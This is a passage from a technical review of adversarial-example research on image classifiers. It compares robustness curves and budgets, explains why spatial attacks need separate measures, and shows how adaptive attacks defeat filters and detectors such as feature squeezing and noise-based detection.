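| L1 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 97.1 | 99.6 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L∞ | 99.2 | 99.6 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The comparison over the whole curve favours the combinations, because the best curve comes from the same pool of attacks as they do, and that pool doesn't include AutoAttack. The comparison at the standard budget doesn't have this problem, because it only counts misclassified images.

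There, the combinations lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack under L2 and 0.6 points more under L1. The largest L2 difference was on an ImageNet network, where accuracy at ε = 3 was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination. Under L∞, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 points more than the combination. It also needed at most 6,691 queries per image on these networks, compared with 12,000 for the combination.

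Testers can also use the curves to stop early. If a new defence's curve is already below an established defence's after 4,000 queries, more queries can only lower it further, so Scionis and colleagues recommend rejecting the new defence then. This is sensible, but it assumes that the established defence's curve is accurate, and a stronger attack might lower that curve too.

Scionis and colleagues warn that their combinations of attacks don't give reliable results for defences that obscure gradients, because all seven attacks in their pool need gradients. AutoAttack partly covers this gap.

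### One budget or the whole curve

A fixed budget suits a defence whose designers claim it withstands changes up to a specific size. If they trained it to withstand L∞ changes of up to 8/255, measuring its accuracy at 8/255 tests that claim directly, and the result can be compared with those of other networks tested in the same way. A fixed-budget attack also needs less computation, because it can stop as soon as it finds any misclassified image within ε, while a minimum-norm attack has to keep looking for a closer one.

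The standard budgets are conventions, but rankings depend on them. Scionis and colleagues ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack at different L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. Under L∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places.

These figures cover a wide range of budgets, including very small ones where the ranking mostly reflects ordinary accuracy. Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of L∞ curves that crossed beyond the standard budget. For L∞, the ranking at the standard budget therefore seems to be a fair guide to the ranking at larger budgets, at least on these networks.

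Scionis and colleagues introduced the Defense Optimality Index to rank defences without choosing a budget. For each image, they take the largest distance that any defence achieved, and these distances give the curve of an ideal defence. A defence's index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the ideal curve. Each area is a mean distance, so the index ranks defences by mean distance.

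This gives every budget equal weight rather than removing the choice of budget. For networks A and B, the ideal distances are 0, 0.6, 0.7, 1.2 and 1.8, with a mean of 0.86. A's index is 0.6/0.86, or 70%, and B's is 84%. B scores higher even though it is only half as accurate as A at ε = 0.5. Someone who cares about barely visible changes would choose A, but would need the full curves to see why.

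The choice of norm matters even more. The CIFAR-10 defence with the highest L∞ index, 87.7%, was trained on L∞ examples and ranked 16th out of 20 under L2, with 54.2%. A single curve would not have revealed this weakness.

### Why spatial attacks need a scale of their own

The L2 or L∞ distance between a warped image and its original is a weak indicator of robustness. Shifting one sharp edge by a quarter of a pixel in a CIFAR-10 image produced an L2 distance of about 2.45. If that shift fools a network, the image still counts as robust on an L2 curve at the standard budget of 0.5.

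The L2 distance between an stAdv image and the original is still an upper bound on the smallest adversarial L2 perturbation, but usually a loose one, since DDN would find a much closer adversarial image.

Researchers therefore report spatial robustness with other measures, such as the average size of the flow, or accuracy within a limit on the flow, angle or shift. Such a limit is a fixed budget, and varying it would give a curve of accuracy against budget for that attack.

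Such a curve can't share an axis with an L2 curve, because a 10-degree rotation has no fixed equivalent in pixel values. The most useful common scale so far is how often people notice the change, which Laidlaw and colleagues used to match stAdv with an L∞ attack.

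## Testing detectors and image filters with minimal perturbations

Some defences filter or screen images instead of changing the classifier. Filters are meant to remove the attacker's changes before classification, and detectors are meant to recognise and reject altered images. Researchers often test both on images generated with Carlini-Wagner, DDN or stAdv.

These attacks make a filter's effect easy to measure, because if the classifier mislabels every test image, any accuracy after filtering comes from the filter. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) attacked 100 MNIST digits in several ways and then rounded every pixel to black or white. On images from the L∞ version of Carlini-Wagner, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. On FGSM images, it rose from 54% to 92%, so the filter corrected about 38 of the 46 images that had fooled the network.

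PGD outputs need the same sorting when the budget is small or the network is robust, but may not need it when the budget is ordinary and the network is undefended. In *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that PGD with a budget of 8/255 fooled a CIFAR-10 network on every image. Carlini-Wagner images can also need sorting, since the L2 version left 10% of images correctly classified in one of the ImageNet tests by Xu and colleagues.

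### Why a weak filter can look strong

With κ = 0, the Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, so a small disturbance can restore the correct label. Suppose a filter blurs the two-pixel image by replacing both pixels with their average. The original, (0.5, 0.5), stays the same. The Carlini-Wagner image, (0.38, 0.34), becomes (0.36, 0.36), where the correct class leads by 0.02, so the filter appears to defeat the attack. But PGD's image at ε = 0.3, (0.32, 0.26), becomes (0.29, 0.29), where the wrong class still leads by 0.47.

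Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested a 3×3 mean blur, which replaces each pixel with the average of the 3×3 block centered on it. After blurring, the network correctly classified 80% of the κ = 0 examples. To make examples that stayed adversarial after blurring, an attacker who didn't account for the blur had to raise κ until the distance from the original image tripled.

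Xiao and colleagues applied the same blur to examples from other attacks. It raised accuracy to at most about 70% on FGSM examples, but only to 45.12% and 50.12% on stAdv examples for two CIFAR-10 networks. They compared these figures with the 80% for Carlini-Wagner and concluded that stAdv examples are more robust.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. The 80% almost certainly comes from MNIST, because the mean distance given with it, 2.05, is the one for an undefended MNIST network. On MNIST, blurring stAdv examples gave accuracies of 59.00%, 64.22% and 79.71% on three networks, and the last is about the same as the Carlini-Wagner result. Blurring also removes detail that a classifier needs, especially from 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 images. Xiao and colleagues don't report accuracy on blurred clean images, so the blur itself may cause some of the remaining errors.

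Still, there is good reason to expect warps to survive blurring. Noise that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 from one pixel to the next shrinks to a third of its size when each pixel is replaced by the average of itself and its two neighbors. The same blur softens a shifted edge but doesn't undo the shift. For example, shifting the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 by a quarter of a pixel changes one value by 0.25. After blurring, the shift changes three values by 0.083 each, the same change as shifting the blurred edge by a quarter of a pixel.

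### Putting the filter inside the attack

A mean blur is a convolutional layer, so an attacker who knows about it can attack the blur and the classifier as a single network. When Carlini and Wagner did this, the average distance to an adversarial example was no larger than without the blur. Xiao and colleagues did the same with stAdv, and its success rate returned to nearly 100%.

The two-pixel example shows why the defence adds so little. After averaging, the correct class leads by 3.5x₁ + 3.5x₂ − 2.5. The nearest point on this new boundary is about (0.357, 0.357), which is 0.202 from the original image, compared with 0.2 without the blur. The filter moves the boundary slightly, and an attack that accounts for the filter finds the new boundary as easily as the old one.

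*Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) tested a noise-reducing detector on Carlini-Wagner images with κ = 0, made by an attacker unaware of the defence, and concluded that the detector outperformed earlier ones. That ranking may be right for such an attacker, but it is little evidence of how the detector would perform against one who raises κ or includes the filter in the attack.

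### Feature squeezing and its adaptive attack

Feature squeezing, a defence proposed by Xu and colleagues, combines simple filters with a detector. One filter reduces the number of brightness levels. To keep b bits per colour value, it multiplies the value by 2ᵇ − 1, rounds to a whole number and divides by 2ᵇ − 1. With 4 bits, neighbouring levels are 17 steps apart on the usual 0–255 scale, so a change of one step usually disappears. A second filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, which removes isolated extreme pixels. A third averages similar patches from different parts of the image.

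Used alone, the 4-bit filter restored the correct label for 84% of Carlini-Wagner L2 examples on CIFAR-10. It did so for at most 10% of L0 examples, because rounding does not remove their few large changes. The 2×2 median filter raised accuracy on the L0 examples to between 85% and 88%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 94.84% to 89.29%.

The detector avoids this loss by using the filters only for comparison. It classifies the image with and without filtering and adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities:

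score = ‖F(x) − F(filtered x)‖₁

If the probabilities for two classes change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 1.4. The detector rejects the image if the highest score from its filters exceeds a threshold, which was 1.14 on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues set the thresholds so that the detector would reject no more than 5% of the unaltered images used for calibration.

The table shows how many successful adversarial examples the combined detector caught. The two Carlini-Wagner columns differ in the target class, which was either the next class in the list or the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

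| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner L2, next class | Carlini-Wagner L2, least likely class | Iterative gradient sign | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 97.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 55.0% | 20.8% |
| ImageNet | 91.5% | 100% | 64.4% | 43.4% |

On the colour datasets, the detector caught Carlini-Wagner examples much better than FGSM examples, although FGSM is by far the weaker attack. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because Carlini-Wagner makes smaller changes, which the filters are good at removing. On CIFAR-10, the mean L2 distance was about 0.29 for Carlini-Wagner with the next class as target and 0.86 for FGSM. Low confidence can't explain the result, because the attacks had been tuned for high confidence, and the network's average confidence in the wrong label was about 98% for the Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10. Raising κ is therefore not enough to make a minimal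 perturbation a hard test.

None of these attacks took the defence into account. He, Wei and colleagues, in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack to it. Rounding has no useful gradient, so their attack ignored the rounding when choosing a step and checked afterwards whether the rounded image was misclassified. It repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the closest success. For the median filter, they built the filter into the attacked model. The attack succeeded on every image in all four of these tests:

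| Filter | Dataset | Mean L2 distance without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 1 bit | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 |
| Rounding to 3 bits | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 |
| 3×3 median | MNIST | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| 2×2 median | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.205 |

The median filter added no robustness. Rounding increased the distance, though an attack with a better substitute for the missing gradient might have found closer adversarial examples. He et al. call the distance of 3.86 very small, but Carlini and Wagner say that people begin to notice the changes on MNIST at 3.81.

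He and colleagues attacked the combined detector by adding a penalty for a high detection score and reported success on every image. Xu and colleagues reran this attack on their own MNIST network with a threshold of 0.0029 instead of about 0.31. Its success rate fell to 68% for untargeted attacks, 44% when the target was the next class, and 24% when it was the least likely class. When they also clipped every pixel change to 0.3, the rates fell to 1%, 0% and 0%.

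The clipped results are poor evidence of robustness. The attack minimised the L2 norm, and the largest pixel change in a successful image averaged 0.79 or more. Clipping the changes to 0.3 removes much of the perturbation, whereas a proper test would search for the best adversarial image within that limit. Xu and colleagues are right, though, that a success rate with no limit on distance doesn't measure robustness, and some of the successful images no longer looked like the original digit. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), Sharma and Chen broke feature squeezing with a stronger attack in 2018.

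### A learned filter against four attacks

Zhou and colleagues trained a neural network to clean attacked images. Its encoder turns an image into a list of features, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from them. During training, a separate network is trained to identify the attack from the features, while the encoder is trained to prevent this. The remaining "attack-invariant" features, which are common to all attacks, are meant to describe the object in the picture rather than the attacker's changes. Another term in the training loss pushes the features towards the same bell-shaped distribution for every attack, to help the filter with attacks it hasn't been trained on.

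The table gives error rates for a version of the filter trained only on targeted and untargeted PGD images. For comparison, it includes HGD, an older denoiser trained on the same two attacks. All the attacks in the table are untargeted.

| Attack | MNIST, no filter | MNIST, new filter | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, new filter | CIFAR-10, HGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64% | 1.16% | 7.67% | 8.21% | 10.41% |
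| PGD | 100% | 1.85% | 100% | 38.66% | 39.44% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 1.45% | 100% | 11.47% | 13.26% |
| DDN | 100% | 1.28% | 99.99% | 14.64% | 16.02% |
| stAdv | 100% | 9.08% | 100% | 36.81% | 42.89% |

Because the unfiltered errors are practically 100%, the table shows directly what the filter restored. On CIFAR-10, the error on Carlini-Wagner images was only about three percentage points higher than on unaltered ones, although the filter had never been trained on Carlini-Wagner images. Carlini-Wagner and DDN images have changed less, which makes them easier to repair, and this is a more likely explanation than the filter's attack-invariant features. The filter did worst on PGD, which it had been trained on, and HGD, which doesn't use those features, also made about three times as many errors on PGD images as on Carlini-Wagner ones.

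The stAdv results are a better test of whether the filter works against an attack it wasn't trained on. The filter reduced the error by more than HGD did, but over a third of the CIFAR-10 images were still misclassified. Adding stAdv images to the training set lowered the MNIST error on untargeted stAdv from 9.08% to 6.52%.

The adaptive tests covered much less. On MNIST, Zhou and colleagues ran targeted PGD through the filter and the classifier together, with a perturbation budget of 0.3. The error was 58.52%, compared with 1.29% when the attack ignored the filter.

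The adaptive test on CIFAR-10 used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues devised for filters without usable gradients. The attack runs the image through the real filter but calculates gradients as if the filter had left it unchanged. Combined with PGD, BPDA raised the CIFAR-10 error to about 61%. The same combination reached only about 25% on MNIST, where an attack using the filter's true gradients had reached 58.52%. BPDA therefore seems to be a weak attack on this filter, and a stronger one would probably raise the CIFAR-10 error well above 61%.

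Zhou and colleagues used Carlini-Wagner and DDN to make images against two older filters, then tested those images on the new filter. The images succeeded against the older filters at least 98% of the time, but the new filter misclassified under 1.5% of them. Since neither attack targeted the new filter directly, the low figure mainly shows that examples made for one filter transferred poorly to another. None of the adaptive tests used a spatial attack.

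### Ten detectors and thirteen defences

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods, including the mean blur, against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker doesn't know about the detector, the second knows everything about it, and the third knows how the defender trained it but has to train a substitute for it. The table shows four of the detectors. The second column gives the share of Carlini-Wagner examples that each detector caught when the attacker didn't know about it. The last two columns give the mean L2 distance of adversarial examples when there is no detector and when the attacker knows everything about the detector.

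| Detector and dataset | Caught, attacker unaware | Distance without detector | Distance with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class, MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network, MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading inner layers, CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Disagreement under dropout, MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

To fool a classifier and a separate detector at once, Carlini and Wagner joined them into one classifier with an additional class for altered images. If D(x) is the detector's output, positive for "altered", the logit of the additional class is

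G(x) = (D(x) + 1) · maxᵢ Z(x)ᵢ

Suppose the highest ordinary logit is 8. If the detector outputs 0.5, the additional logit is 12 and the joint classifier chooses "altered". If the detector outputs −0.5, the additional logit is 4 and the joint classifier chooses the ordinary class. The standard Carlini-Wagner attack can then target a wrong ordinary class, and if it succeeds, it also evades the detector.

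The dropout detector still caught 60% of the images made with this construction. It runs the network 30 times with different units randomly switched off and measures how much the results disagree. This measure uses probabilities instead of logits, so no single penalty weight c works well. Carlini and Wagner instead added up the logit losses of several copies of the network, each with random units switched off, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have seemed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of it.

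Dropout was the only one of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner didn't consider completely broken. On CIFAR-10, it increased the distance needed to evade detection about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes were still imperceptible. Another detector worked on MNIST only because the edges of the digit images are nearly always pure black and the attack had lightened them slightly. On CIFAR-10, it did not distinguish altered images from unaltered ones.

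By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also tested it with an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen published defences they examined, mostly with simpler attacks than the original papers had used. They found that many of the original tests had reused an attack designed for another defence, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

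One of the thirteen shows why neither minimal perturbations nor PGD images are enough to test a detector. The defence, called *The Odds are Odd*, adds random noise η to an image and checks how the gap between the predicted class y and each other class i changes:

score = E[Z(x + η)ᵢ − Z(x + η)ᵧ] + (Z(x)ᵧ − Z(x)ᵢ)

Here E is the average over many random draws of the noise. The first part is large if noise tends to change the label, and the second is large if the network is very confident without noise. An ordinary image might have a lead of 5 that noise reduces to 4.5, for a score of 0.5. A Carlini-Wagner image might have a lead of only 0.1, but noise puts another class ahead by 3, so it scores 3.1. A PGD image might have a lead of 30 that noise reduces to 20, for a score of 10. The detector catches the Carlini-Wagner image because of the first part and the PGD image because of the second.

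Tramèr and colleagues avoided both extremes by choosing an unaltered image from another class and changing the attacked image until its logits matched that image's. In the two-pixel example, setting κ to 1 has a similar effect, since it matches the original lead. The defence's developers had claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks within an L∞ budget of 8/255. It caught 17% of the images made by matching logits, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, and the classifier mislabelled every image.

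### What to report

Researchers who test a filter or detector with Carlini-Wagner should report κ and preferably try a range of values, up to the network's confidence on unaltered images. They should also report the size of the changes with and without the defence, in the same norm as the robustness claim. Tramèr and colleagues criticise one paper for measuring accuracy within an L∞ limit using Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which are L2 attacks and aren't designed to stay within that limit.

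The report should say whether the attack used the gradients of the whole defence, approximated them, or only transferred images from another model, because the word "adaptive" doesn't specify what the attacker knew. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so surviving one is weak evidence that a defence is robust.

The share of attacks a detector catches is hard to interpret without the share of unaltered images it wrongly rejects. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting at least the detection rate when the detector rejects 1% of unaltered images. The inner-layer detector in the table above caught 81% of attacks but rejected 28% of unaltered images, which would make it useless for most purposes.

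Finally, testers have to report how they counted altered images that never fooled the classifier. Xu and colleagues left them out of their main detection rates because it isn't clear whether a detector should reject them. Their detector caught 98% of the successful attacks on MNIST but only 20% of the failed ones. In a stricter comparison, which allowed only 0.4% false alarms, it caught 78.75% of the successful attacks and 69.08% of all attacked images. On CIFAR-10, where nearly every attack had succeeded, the two rates differed by only one percentage point.
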